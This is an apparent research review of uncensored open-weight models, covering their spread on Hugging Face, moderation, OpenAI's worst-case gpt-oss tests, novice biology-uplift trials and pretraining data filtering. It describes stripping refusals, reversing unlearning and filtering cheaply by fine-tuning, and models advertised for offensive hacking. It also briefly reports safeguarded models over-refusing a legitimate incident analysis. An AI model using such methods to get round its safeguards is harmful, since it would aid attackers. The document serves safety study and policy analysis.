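When Hugging Face deletes an original model, its copies remain and keep working, because each copy is a complete model. The originals in the 10a Labs study had an average of 2.4 compressed copies each. The most copied producer had 192 originals with about 1,800 copies, or more than nine each. Lin and colleagues found 3,826 of the models they studied, a third of the total, on at least one of five other platforms. Hugging Face cannot delete copies on those platforms or on private computers.

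After changing its policy, Civitai, another model-sharing site, deleted at least 50,000 image models designed to recreate the likeness of real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that users had uploaded thousands of the deleted models to Hugging Face. Civitai's deletions may have made the models harder for casual users to find, but they did not remove them from circulation.

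10a Labs suggests that the few large copiers are a better target than the many producers. This seems partly right, because action against three accounts could affect half of the compressed copies. But the second-largest copier's account, with its 936 copies, disappeared from Hugging Face after the researchers had collected their data, and they say its models persist as downstream copies. They don't say who removed the account or how many downstream copies there are. Copying is also partly automated, so another account could probably make new copies as long as the originals remained available. A platform would have to keep acting against both producers and copiers to reduce the supply for long.

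Companies also add to the supply. Venice.ai, which sells access to many AI models, commissioned an uncensored model from the creator of Dolphin, and hobbyists then published 73 repackaged copies of it. Anybody could still run the model if Venice.ai closed.

Paid services that host uncensored models give someone a chance to see misuse. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among the 529 on OpenRouter. A year later, SC Media's *Abliteration AI launches service for uncensored AI models* reported that Abliteration.ai was selling browser access to altered versions of models such as GLM-5.3. Wright (2026), in *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI’*, reported a lower-priced version in late October, the same week that researchers disclosed two serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by most websites. These services let people use models too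 large for their own computers, so they can offer more serious help than a small model on a laptop.

### What Hugging Face forbids and what it removes

The part of Hugging Face's policy that applies most directly to hacking bans content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that attempts to generate malicious code, as reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*. Hugging Face can remove material that breaks its rules and suspend or close the account behind it, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*.

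The word "designed" is hard to apply here because, as Stokel-Walker observes, somebody who removes a model's safeguards has not necessarily designed it for attacks. An uncensored model may write malicious code on request, but it will also write a crime novel or answer a medical question.

In early October 2026 Hugging Face took down an altered version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber work. A month later, Stokel-Walker found that the same account still offered another altered version whose name did not mention such work. Users had to accept conditions before downloading it, and its maker claimed that it refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Hugging Face also still hosted models from other accounts that were openly advertised for offensive cybersecurity, so the models' stated purpose alone does not explain its decisions. The makers of one of these models claimed that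 in tests it had produced working ransomware and keyloggers (programs that record what a victim types). Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

One possible explanation is that Hugging Face mostly waits for complaints. Lin and colleagues describe its moderation as dependent on user reports. In *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023), the company said it preferred to let users and model authors resolve conflicts together and would intervene "only when necessary". Hugging Face also lists steps it can take short of deletion, such as making a model less visible, asking its author to make it private and restricting who can download it.

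Waiting for complaints doesn't fully explain why Hugging Face leaves models up, though. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* describes an earlier case in which journalists sent the company links to models for making sexual images of real people. The company removed only some of them.

It is also unclear how many uncensored models Hugging Face has taken any action on. Lin and colleagues found a "Not For All Audiences" label on 1,916 (16.5%) of the models they counted, and treat it as a sign that Hugging Face had found a breach of its policy. But according to Hugging Face's instructions, a user can propose this label and the model's author approves it. Many of the 1,916 labels may therefore come from makers who were open about what they had uploaded. The label also has little effect, because visitors can click past the warning.

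A rule that depends on stated purpose also gives makers an incentive to say less about what their models are for. The account that lost its GLM-5.3 model could upload the same weights under a blander name, which would make the model harder for moderators and researchers to identify.

The companies that made the original models are badly placed to fill the gap. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face and found that only 21.2% referred to an acceptable use policy. Most had standard open-source licences, which allow few such restrictions. Applications face even fewer obstacles, since GitHub explicitly allows software with both legitimate and harmful security uses and says it assumes good intentions.

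### The case for uncensored models, and the replies

Safeguarded models sometimes refuse people with good reasons to ask, as they did when Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack on its systems in July 2026. *When Guardrails Go Wrong* treats the episode as clear evidence that open models make cyber defence easier.

It is evidence for that, but it doesn't show that anyone needs an uncensored model. Neither that article nor ThreatDown's account mentions anyone removing the refusals of the open-weight model that Hugging Face used instead. The company needed a model that would read attack logs and keep them in-house, which is much more limited than needing one that will answer anything.

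Security researchers have a stronger claim when their work requires them to imitate an attacker, for example by writing an exploit to find out whether a flaw is dangerous. According to SC Media's summary, a co-founder of Abliteration.ai told TechCrunch that defenders need to "move as fast as possible" by modelling bad actors. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, developer of the automated removal tool, says that most of the demand comes from legitimate research. Weidmann and the co-founder both have an interest in this being true, and neither has published figures to settle it. But Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey who worries about free distribution, also accepts that unrestricted models are effective tools for defenders, according to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a summary of Stokel-Walker's article.

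A provider can give vetted defenders a less restricted hosted model, as Anthropic does with Mythos. This would meet much of the need without giving the same help to everyone. A downloaded model still has advantages for an independent researcher whom no company has approved, or for a team that cannot send confidential data to an outside provider.

In a 2023 blog post called *Uncensored Models*, Eric Hartford, who created Dolphin, objected to companies imposing one set of values on users from many cultures, and argued that a computer should do what its owner wants. He also gave examples of legitimate work that refusals obstruct, such as writing a novel with evil characters. He thought people should be able to choose their own alignment and add it to an unaligned model, and he did not oppose alignment in general.

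Someone building a children's tutor and someone building a tool for crime writers need different restrictions, and Hartford's approach would let each choose them. The figures on use also give him some support. Most makers advertise general conversation or sexual content, much of which is presumably lawful, and very few advertise hacking. But people who want a model for crime won't add any restrictions, and a small share of users could do a large share of the harm even if most users are harmless.

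何 reports that Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits of these models do not outweigh the risks, partly because nobody can control a model after its release. People who disagree with Flick can reasonably reply that criminals would remove the refusals themselves if Hugging Face deleted every uncensored model. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* describes tests in which researchers bypassed the safeguards of all 21 leading open-weight models they tried to alter. Sokhansanj cites a 2024 experiment in which stripping most of the safeguards from a model with 70 billion parameters cost less than $200.

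Woodward answers that a determined criminal altering a model is different from a popular website offering the result to everyone. The evidence on applications supports this. Developers had thousands of uncensored models to choose from and mostly used the few they could install with one command, which suggests that even small inconveniences affect what people do. Stricter hosting rules would probably reduce casual misuse but do little to stop a skilled group. How much harm they would prevent depends on whether it comes mainly from large numbers of unskilled people or from a few skilled ones, and neither count measures this.

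Companies that sell hosted models stand to gain from restrictions on open ones, and Wright (2026) argues in *AI's 'Abliteration' Problem Is Bigger Than China* that the alarm is at least as much about winning the AI race as about safety. But Hugging Face also has a commercial interest in keeping open models popular, because it now belongs to Nvidia, which sells the chips that people use to run them.

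Andrew Arditi, whose research helped establish how refusal works inside a model, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn". He would like researchers to look for a middle way between models that only their developers control and models with almost no restrictions, so that users could customise a model without removing all of its safeguards. A hosted provider could offer this today, because it can keep some restrictions on its own servers that customers cannot change. A downloaded model would need safeguards that survive deliberate attempts to remove them, and the Waterloo tests found none among the leading open models.

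## How dangerous a model becomes without safeguards: OpenAI's worst-case test and trials with novices

Because people can strip the safeguards from leading open models, a developer who wants to know how dangerous a model could become has to test it without safeguards. Removing refusals gets the model to answer, but the answer may be wrong, and a person who gets a correct one may not be able to act on it. Researchers check whether answers are correct by giving models exams. To learn whether people can act on the answers, they have to observe people using the models.

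### OpenAI's worst-case version of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make the larger model as harmful as possible. Developers of open models had usually reported how often a new model refused harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this tests the wrong version of the model, because a determined attacker will alter it first.

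OpenAI's researchers first trained the model further by rewarding it for complying, after which it refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general ability. They also trained versions to be as good as possible at biology and at hacking. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, specialist data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. Few real attackers could do as well, since OpenAI used its own in-house training methods. Hobbyists who remove refusals with an automated tool do not give the model new biology or hacking skills.

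The researchers compared the altered model with three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and with o3, one of OpenAI's strongest hosted models at the time. For biology, they used a version of o3 that did not refuse, to represent the most an attacker could get by jailbreaking it. The study therefore also compares an altered open model with a jailbroken hosted one.

The relevant threshold was "High", a level in OpenAI's internal rules for severe risks. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices enough extra help to create known biological threats. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High, but was already treating ChatGPT Agent, a newer hosted product, as High in biology.

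### What the altered model could do

The altered gpt-oss scored below o3 on three of OpenAI's four biology tests and one point above it on the other. The researchers ran four more tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks. On those, the altered model roughly matched o3 on average and scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with web access. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) and the study also give experts' scores on the first four tests.

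| Test | Experts' score | Altered gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Long questions about biological threats | About 20% | Above the experts |
| Practical knowledge that people rarely write down | 63% for a strong individual, 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two |
| Correcting errors in published laboratory procedures | 42% for the median expert | Below |
| Correcting errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% for a strong individual | Below |

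The released version of gpt-oss scored zero on the long questions because it refused to answer them. Once it stopped refusing and had extra training in searching the web, it beat the experts. A developer who looked only at refusals would have rated the model very safe on these questions. The other three tests consist mostly of ordinary laboratory questions, which the released version seldom refused, so its safety training offered little protection there even before anyone altered it. No model in the comparison, including o3, reached the expert level on either of the tests on correcting errors, which are probably the closest to the problems a person meets in a laboratory.

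The extra training in hacking achieved very little. The altered model scored three points below o3 on professional-level security puzzles, and its gain over the original was within the margin of error. No model could complete any of five simulated network attacks unaided. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures were general ones, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon on a promising approach.

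Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need about 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them. Someone searching a private copy of a program for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but an attacker trying to stay hidden on a live network probably could not. These hacking results are the most out of date, since open models from 2026 such as GLM-5.3 are far more capable.

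In August 2025, a user who jailbroke o3 got slightly better help than one with a version of gpt-oss that experts had altered in an expensive process, but only the gpt-oss user could pass the model on to others.

### The decision to release

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, reviewed the tests and concluded that the altered model did not reach High in either biology or hacking. OpenAI also found that on most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model performed nearly as well as the altered one. OpenAI released both models on 5 August 2025.

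METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, was one of the outside reviewers that had commented on the methods beforehand. It made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI said it had adopted nine. METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for High. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not share them. Outsiders can see that the altered model scored below o3 on most tests, but they cannot check what score would have stopped the release.

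METR's review was limited. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, OpenAI approved the text before publication, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. The threat METR was asked to consider also excluded one plausible route, as METR notes. A biology company with far more resources than the imagined attacker might retrain gpt-oss for legitimate research and publish the improved weights, which an attacker could then use as a starting point.

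### Judging a release by what it adds

OpenAI reasons that a developer should judge an open model by what it can do after alteration and by how much it adds to what people can already download. The first criterion is hard to dispute, given how many altered models are in circulation. The argument for the second is that nobody can recall the models already released. Withholding gpt-oss would have deprived honest users of a useful model without taking anything away from a person who could download Kimi K2.

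The comparison also has a weakness, because the models used as the baseline keep improving. In OpenAI's evaluation, the main comparison was at first with DeepSeek R1, and SecureBio found that the altered gpt-oss generally did better. Partway through, other companies released Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2. OpenAI added them to the comparison, and they proved competitive with the altered gpt-oss. This strengthened the case for releasing gpt-oss, even though the model had not become any safer. The next developer could then include gpt-oss among the available models it uses as a baseline.

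Wallace and colleagues say that developers should consider absolute risk as well as the risk each release adds, so that a series of releases does not reach High without any single large step. Suppose developers agreed that a model could be released if it scored no more than five points above the best existing open model on some test of dangerous knowledge. Ten releases, each four points better than the last, would all follow the rule and together raise the best available score by 40 points.

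A fixed limit would stop the series, and High is supposed to be one. But other developers cannot follow a limit that only OpenAI knows, and outsiders would not notice if OpenAI moved it. High is also defined by how much *extra* help a novice gets. If the novice is assumed to already have last year's open models, the limit rises with every release. Measuring the extra help against an internet search without AI, as most trials with people do, would avoid this problem.

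OpenAI did not give the rival open models the same harmful training, so its comparison probably overstated how much gpt-oss added. But a release can also add risk by making an existing level of ability available on cheaper hardware, which a comparison of scores would miss. The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, runs on a single specialised chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller one needs as little as 16 gigabytes in total. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that ease of use might matter but did not measure it.

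Marginal risk is therefore reasonable evidence about a single release, but it is a poor rule for a long series of them. OpenAI had a good case in August 2025 because its model also seemed to fall below an absolute threshold of danger. The strength of that case depends on how well test scores predict what a novice can do.

### Active Site's laboratory trial

According to METR (2026), the scores looked alarming because, in early 2025, o3 did better than 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, set out to test whether that ability would help a beginner in the laboratory.

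*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safeguard classifiers.

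The participants worked in an equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They had five tasks, which together imitated a procedure with dangerous uses, and nobody gave them instructions. The preregistered main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so. The difference is far too small to distinguish from chance.

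Too few participants succeeded for the trial to rule out a useful benefit. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% in the AI group and 18.8% in the internet group. With so few successes, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds. The lack of a significant difference therefore shows that AI did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but it is much weaker evidence about smaller effects.

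The AI group tended to do better on other measures. It had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. The most notable gap was on a task that 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group completed. That gap was just short of statistical significance, though it was significant among people who attended nearly every session. The AI group also got further through the intermediate steps.

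The researchers later combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 (about a quarter less likely) to 2.62, and an 85.5% probability that AI helped at all. This is the trial's most informative estimate, but it deserves less trust than the main result because the researchers chose the method after seeing the results.

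Judging by the logs, such capable models may have helped so little because they often gave wrong details on one task, which beginners are poorly placed to notice. People with AI first requested materials sooner than those without it, but their requests were correct about as often. Heavy users of AI did no better than light users on the one task where the researchers could check this. People with and without AI both rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because videos show manual techniques.

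The trial also helps interpret OpenAI's test, because o3 was one of the models available to the AI group. An altered gpt-oss that roughly matches o3 on exams would probably not have helped these beginners much more. It might have helped less, since it handles only text and 60% of the AI group uploaded images.

Experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) had also expected much more of the AI group, forecasting that 27% of it would complete the core tasks, compared with 12% of the internet group. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that if a future trial found a fivefold benefit, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be only about twice as high.

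Unlike the trial's participants, a real attacker would have to set up a laboratory and obtain materials. But the participants were disadvantaged because they could work only during the sessions and had little practice in getting good answers from models. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

### Why novices did better at a computer

A second study, published the same month, found a much larger benefit when novices only had to produce answers. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people difficult biology problems to solve at a computer, some with AI models and some with only the internet. Ten had no scientific background and worked through many questions in both conditions. The other 47 had scientific and programming backgrounds, and most did a single longer task. The models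 were again from 2025 and included o3.

AI raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, making it about three and a half times as high. The study's headline figure of 4.16 times more accurate is a ratio of odds. People with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

The models often did better alone than novices did using them. On one test the models scored 49% alone, while novices using them scored 25%. On another the scores were 61% and 42%. So even before any laboratory work, users can miss part of what a model knows because they ask the wrong question or reject a good answer. This loss might shrink as people gain experience with AI, or as models do more of the work.

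On one long task, Zhang and colleagues gave all participants the key research paper. People with AI scored 53% and people without it scored 58%, so AI showed no clear benefit. The researchers suspect that AI would have helped mainly by finding the paper. Model refusals and a missing instruction also affected this task, so the result is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that a model adds less when a person already has the right source.

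Of the study's participants with AI, 89.6% gave no indication of difficulty in getting past the safeguards. Zhang and colleagues conclude that safeguards hardly reduce misuse, but this goes too far. OpenAI's tests showed that models seldom refuse biology questions that look like ordinary laboratory work, even when the knowledge could be misused, so many participants may have asked questions that no safeguard was meant to stop. The figure shows that a user can get a lot of relevant help without a jailbreak, but not that the same user could get help with an openly dangerous request.

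### Later evidence, and people with some training

A larger trial followed in July 2026. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) asked 527 non-experts to write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. One group used an unnamed model that had not yet been released, a second used only ordinary internet search, and a third wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model's help. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used AI.

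The researchers counted an improvement as material only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the grading scale for both new and revised plans. The model met this standard only in the radiological field. Biology showed the least improvement of the four fields. An earlier, much smaller trial by the research organisation RAND, using models from 2023, had also found no significant difference in biological attack plans.

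The graders separately judged the model's instructions to be as good as an expert teacher's 69% of the time in chemistry and 68% in the radiological field, but people's plans improved materially only in the radiological field. Expert-level instruction was evidently not enough to guarantee a material improvement. The standard for one was demanding, though, and could have missed smaller benefits. In chemistry, for example, the model improved some non-technical parts of the revised plans. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so even the radiological result only shows what experts thought looked workable on paper.

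Amazon, where several of the researchers work, responded to the radiological result by adding protective examples to the model's training and updating its content filter. When the researchers repeated the test, the model no longer exceeded the threshold. Neither fix would reliably last on a downloaded model, so a developer who found the same problem in an open model would need a more durable fix or have to keep the weights private.

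All three trials focused on people with little relevant knowledge. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review published in September, calls the laboratory evidence mixed and suggests that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues looked for this pattern on one task and did not find it, but they had excluded anyone with more than two weeks of practical experience in the relevant techniques. A model's wrong details would also hinder trained users the least.

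Both February studies used models from mid-2025. Anthropic's more worrying judgement of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 concerns much newer models, though it did not come from a randomised laboratory trial. Open models have also improved. If they have not fallen further behind closed models, the best of them are now better than any model Active Site's participants used, and that trial's modest results are no longer a safe guide to what a person can do with an open model.

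## Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training: the Deep Ignorance experiment

Refusal training teaches a model to decline requests but leaves the underlying knowledge in place, so someone who removes an open model's refusals doesn't have to teach it any biology. A developer can try to prevent this by finding texts on the dangerous subject and removing them from the training collection before pretraining, so that the model never learns the material. Researchers call this training-data filtering. In the magicians' case, the developer would remove the books and forum posts about the sawing illusion. If someone later removed the model's refusals, it still couldn't explain the trick.

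*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on biology that could help someone make a weapon. The team came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and EleutherAI, which had released GPT-J, the model behind WormGPT.

### How the screening worked

As a stand-in for the most dangerous knowledge, the researchers used 24,453 published papers on subjects close to biological weapons. The papers came from WMDP, a public collection of papers and test questions often used to check safeguards.

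The first stage of the screening checked each training document against a list of keywords. To build the list, a language model read about 15,000 of the papers and picked out scientific terms that rarely appear in ordinary text. A second check cut the list to 6,178 terms. About nine in ten documents contained fewer than two of them and stayed in the collection without further review.

The remaining documents could go to a second stage, where a small classifier classified each one by subject. The researchers trained it on about 198,000 labelled documents. Some were papers that a language model had rewritten as lectures, exams or articles, so that the classifier would also recognise their subject matter outside scientific journals.

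The second stage is needed because the keyword list is crude. In one test the list caught 98% of the relevant documents, but more than half of what it flagged was harmless. Deleting every flagged document would remove a lot of ordinary biology. Using the classifier to keep the harmless ones avoids much of that loss but lets a few more dangerous documents through.

Building the keyword list, training the classifier and screening the whole collection in two stages together added 0.83% to the computing needed to train the model.

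### What the filtered models knew

The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words and word fragments). They used the unfiltered collection for one model and filtered versions for the others, adding text to the filtered versions so that every model was trained on the same amount.

WMDP's questions have four possible answers, so guessing would score 25%, but a model that knows no biology can score 46% by always choosing the longest answer. The researchers therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone. They also ran a harder version, with the same 25% baseline, in which the model rated each answer separately and could not compare them.

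| Screening | Multiple choice | Answers rated separately | General ability (average of four tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Keywords only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Keywords first, both stages for the last part of training | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Both stages throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing on the harder version of the test, but scored about ten points above chance on the multiple-choice version. Either they had kept some of the knowledge or the answer options still contained clues. General ability hardly changed, and differences of a point or two between single models mean little.

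Even the unfiltered model was weak, scoring 43%. O'Brien and colleagues had stopped training once their models passed 50% on the original questions, and the models were not competitive with other open models of their size. The experiment shows that filtering can keep a small model from learning a modest amount of biology, but it is less direct evidence about a model that would otherwise rival experts.

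### How long the ignorance lasted

To simulate an attack, the researchers then trained the models on the papers that the filter was meant to exclude. The filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps (updates to the weights) and 305 million tokens. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining have usually failed within several hundred steps, and filtering did more than ten times better than the best of these safeguards in the study.

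Companies often fine-tune an open model on their own harmless documents, which can weaken its safeguards by accident. In the experiment, fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly disabled the safeguards added after pretraining, but it did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of dangerous biology.

Running 10,000 steps is cheap, however. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an attacker with a suitable dataset could reverse the Deep Ignorance filter for less than $100 of computing. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They expect the dataset to be the real obstacle, and note that WMDP's datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

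That comparison probably overstates the obstacle, because the $200,000 also paid for writing the test questions, and the papers came from PubMed, a public index. Selecting published papers is much easier than obtaining secret ones. Still, the free tool that hobbyists use to remove refusals would not restore biology that was filtered out of the training data. An attacker would have to know which papers matter, collect them and train the model on them, and the novices in the laboratory trials would have found the first step hard.

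### Unlearning and tamper-resistant training

Developers have to filter the data before training, so one who later discovers a gap in the filter may have to train the model again from the start. The contract for training the Deep Ignorance models was worth $476,000, and a leading model costs far more. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to remove knowledge from a finished model, an approach called machine unlearning.

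Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), a common method, trains the model so that dangerous text produces a random pattern of internal activity while other text produces the same activity as before. Circuit breaking trains the model so that dangerous text produces internal activity unlike what it originally produced. In tamper-resistant training, the developer repeatedly simulates attacks that try to bring out the unwanted knowledge and adjusts the weights so that the attacks fail.

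These methods appear to work well until someone tampers with the model. Circuit breaking did slightly better than filtering on O'Brien and colleagues' multiple-choice questions and slightly worse on the harder version. But *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a supplement to the International AI Safety Report, cites research in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples reversed unlearning. O'Brien and colleagues did not test the best-known tamper-resistant method, partly because in two earlier evaluations it held up poorly against fine-tuning, made models less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities. Instead, they tested circuit breaking combined with training against simulated attacks, which did about as well as circuit breaking alone.

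The likely explanation is that unlearning mostly disrupts a model's access to what it knows. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, saw signs of this when they fine-tuned models on medical text, which they used as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. The model unlearned with RMU began much worse at predicting medical text than the models trained on filtered data, but recovered almost immediately. The filtered models improved gradually, as models do when learning something new.

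Their results also suggest that filtering's advantage over unlearning depends on the kind of filter. In their largest models, undoing a filter that removed whole documents, as the Deep Ignorance filter did, took only about 1.5 times as much fine-tuning as undoing the unlearning method RMU. Undoing a filter that removed individual words took 13 times as much as undoing RMU.

### Finer filters and removable modules

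If a news story about a war contains two useful sentences about a disease, a whole-document filter can only keep or remove the entire story. Rathi and Radford instead trained a classifier to mark the medical words and word fragments within each document, and hid only those from the model.

The researchers measured the effect by how much computing an ordinary model would need to predict medical text equally well. To match their largest word-filtered model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, an ordinary model would need about one seven-thousandth of the computing used to train the filtered one. With whole-document filtering, the figure was about one thirtieth. The word-filtered model scored close to chance on two medical exams. When asked about bone cysts, a filtered model described them as "a type of bacteria".

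Glarou and Jaggi's *DETER*, published in November 2026, combined filtering with active suppression. After every 50 ordinary training steps, their method took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical documents. At about a billion parameters, the suppressed model needed 20 times as much fine-tuning as a model that was only filtered to match an unfiltered model on medical articles. Applying RMU to the filtered model increased the fine-tuning needed by only about half. O'Brien and colleagues had also tried to improve on filtering, by training a model on false biology, but found no convincing benefit.

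The improvement in *DETER* is large only in relative terms. The filtered model caught up after 0.1 million tokens and the suppressed one after 2.09 million, both far below the 305 million in Deep Ignorance. But the studies used different measures. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicted medical articles, and a model can presumably improve at this by learning the articles' style before it can answer questions about medicine. Their figures are good evidence that suppression adds protection beyond filtering, but they don't show how much training it would take to restore a dangerous ability.

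Filtering also withholds knowledge from people with a good use for it, such as vaccine researchers. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) address this in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* by training a model with removable parts. Texts on virology, for example, always update a small virology module and update the rest of the model only some of the time. The developer can then switch the module off for the public and leave it on for approved users. With this method, the developer can serve five groups from one training run, while filtering would need a separate run for each group.

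Removing a module worked about as well as filtering the data in models of up to five billion parameters. It also resisted fine-tuning better than unlearning did, although the test used only about half a million tokens. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) had tried a related method, but on models of at most 254 million parameters. For an open release, the developer would have to delete the module from the published weights, because users could switch a disabled module back on as easily as they can turn off a classifier.

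### What filtering can't prevent

A filtered model can still use dangerous information it is given. O'Brien and colleagues gave their models 1,000 questions, each with a summary of a paper that contained the answer, and the filtered models did well. Similarly, a user could paste a library chapter on the sawing illusion into a chat and ask for a simpler explanation, or a model with web access might find the chapter itself. Circuit breaking made the models bad at using such passages, but no defence in the study withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text.

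O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a search tool can find the information, a person could use the same tool without the model. The computer-based trial described earlier offers some support for this, since AI showed no clear benefit on a long task when everyone received the key research paper. But a beginner may not know which paper to look for, or may not understand it, and a filtered model with good general science knowledge could help with both.

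It is also uncertain how well filtering will work in much larger models. Rathi and Radford and Roland and colleagues both found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size, which is encouraging. But Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that filtering misses, or from a handful supplied by a user. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether a model could also work out missing facts from harmless ones. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that researchers have not established which training content leads to which abilities.

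Filtering may not be much harder to reverse in larger models, either. In *DETER*, filtered models with a billion parameters needed no more medical text to catch up than models a tenth that size. Larger models use more compute per token, so reversing the filtering takes more compute, but the increase is from a very low level.

Hacking is harder to filter than biology. A model can be an excellent programming assistant without knowing how to modify a virus, but the skills that help it find and fix a flaw in a program also help it exploit one. Bengio and colleagues note that strong coding ability is commercially valuable, so developers have little reason to give it up. Roland and colleagues isolated cybersecurity as one of their modules, but they built that module from research papers and left most programming code in the main part of the model. Their result shows that a developer can separate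 the literature on security, but it is much weaker evidence that a developer can separate the practical skill of breaking into a computer.

Some harms don't depend on scarce knowledge that filtering could remove. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies in which models trained on data filtered for toxic text were sometimes easier to trick. They suggest that filtering works for precise facts that appear in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with anything. Filtering probably wouldn't prevent phishing either, since any model that can write a polite business email has most of what it needs to write a fraudulent one.

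### Who filters, and how well

Rathi and Radford say that most leading AI companies use basic filtering, and cite documents from OpenAI, Google and Meta. But in August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the developers that mentioned filtering gave precise details of what they had removed, how much, or how they had checked the result.

On its own, a developer's use of filtering is weak evidence that its model is protected. According to Casper and colleagues, OpenAI's worst-case study found one form of filtering ineffective in gpt-oss. They think the results may depend on how a developer does the filtering, but the published documents contain too little information to compare a filter that worked with one that didn't.

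Developers of specialised biology models have been more specific. These models learn from protein or gene sequences instead of ordinary text, and many are open. The makers of two of them, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, left large groups of viruses out of the training data. Maiwald and colleagues tested this kind of filtering on their own protein models, which had up to three billion parameters. Filtering made the models worse on viral proteins but left their performance on other proteins largely intact. Training on the missing data then restored nearly all of the lost performance, at a computing cost of about $80 even for the largest model. Filtering offers little protection for these models because public databases already hold the missing data in a form the models can train on. Restoring a chatbot's knowledge of weapons would take more work.

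### Which risks filtering reduces

Filtering is unusual in helping against both altered open models and jailbroken hosted ones. Neither stripping the refusals from a filtered model nor jailbreaking it can bring out knowledge the model never acquired. O'Brien and colleagues tested their filtered models with two kinds of adversarial prompt. The filtered models revealed less than the unfiltered model, though circuit breaking did better against one kind. If a disguised request gets past a safeguard classifier, a filtered model may still answer it incorrectly.

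Filtering can also be more useful in hosted models, because the provider controls what they can look up. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could connect a filtered model to a database of sensitive research only for approved users. Legitimate researchers could then benefit from the model's ability to use supplied information, which is a weakness in an open model.

For open models, the benefit of filtering depends on what other developers do, because a malicious user can choose an equally capable unfiltered model. Filtering would therefore do the most good if all developers of leading open models adopted it before their models became much more useful for making weapons than the models malicious users already have.

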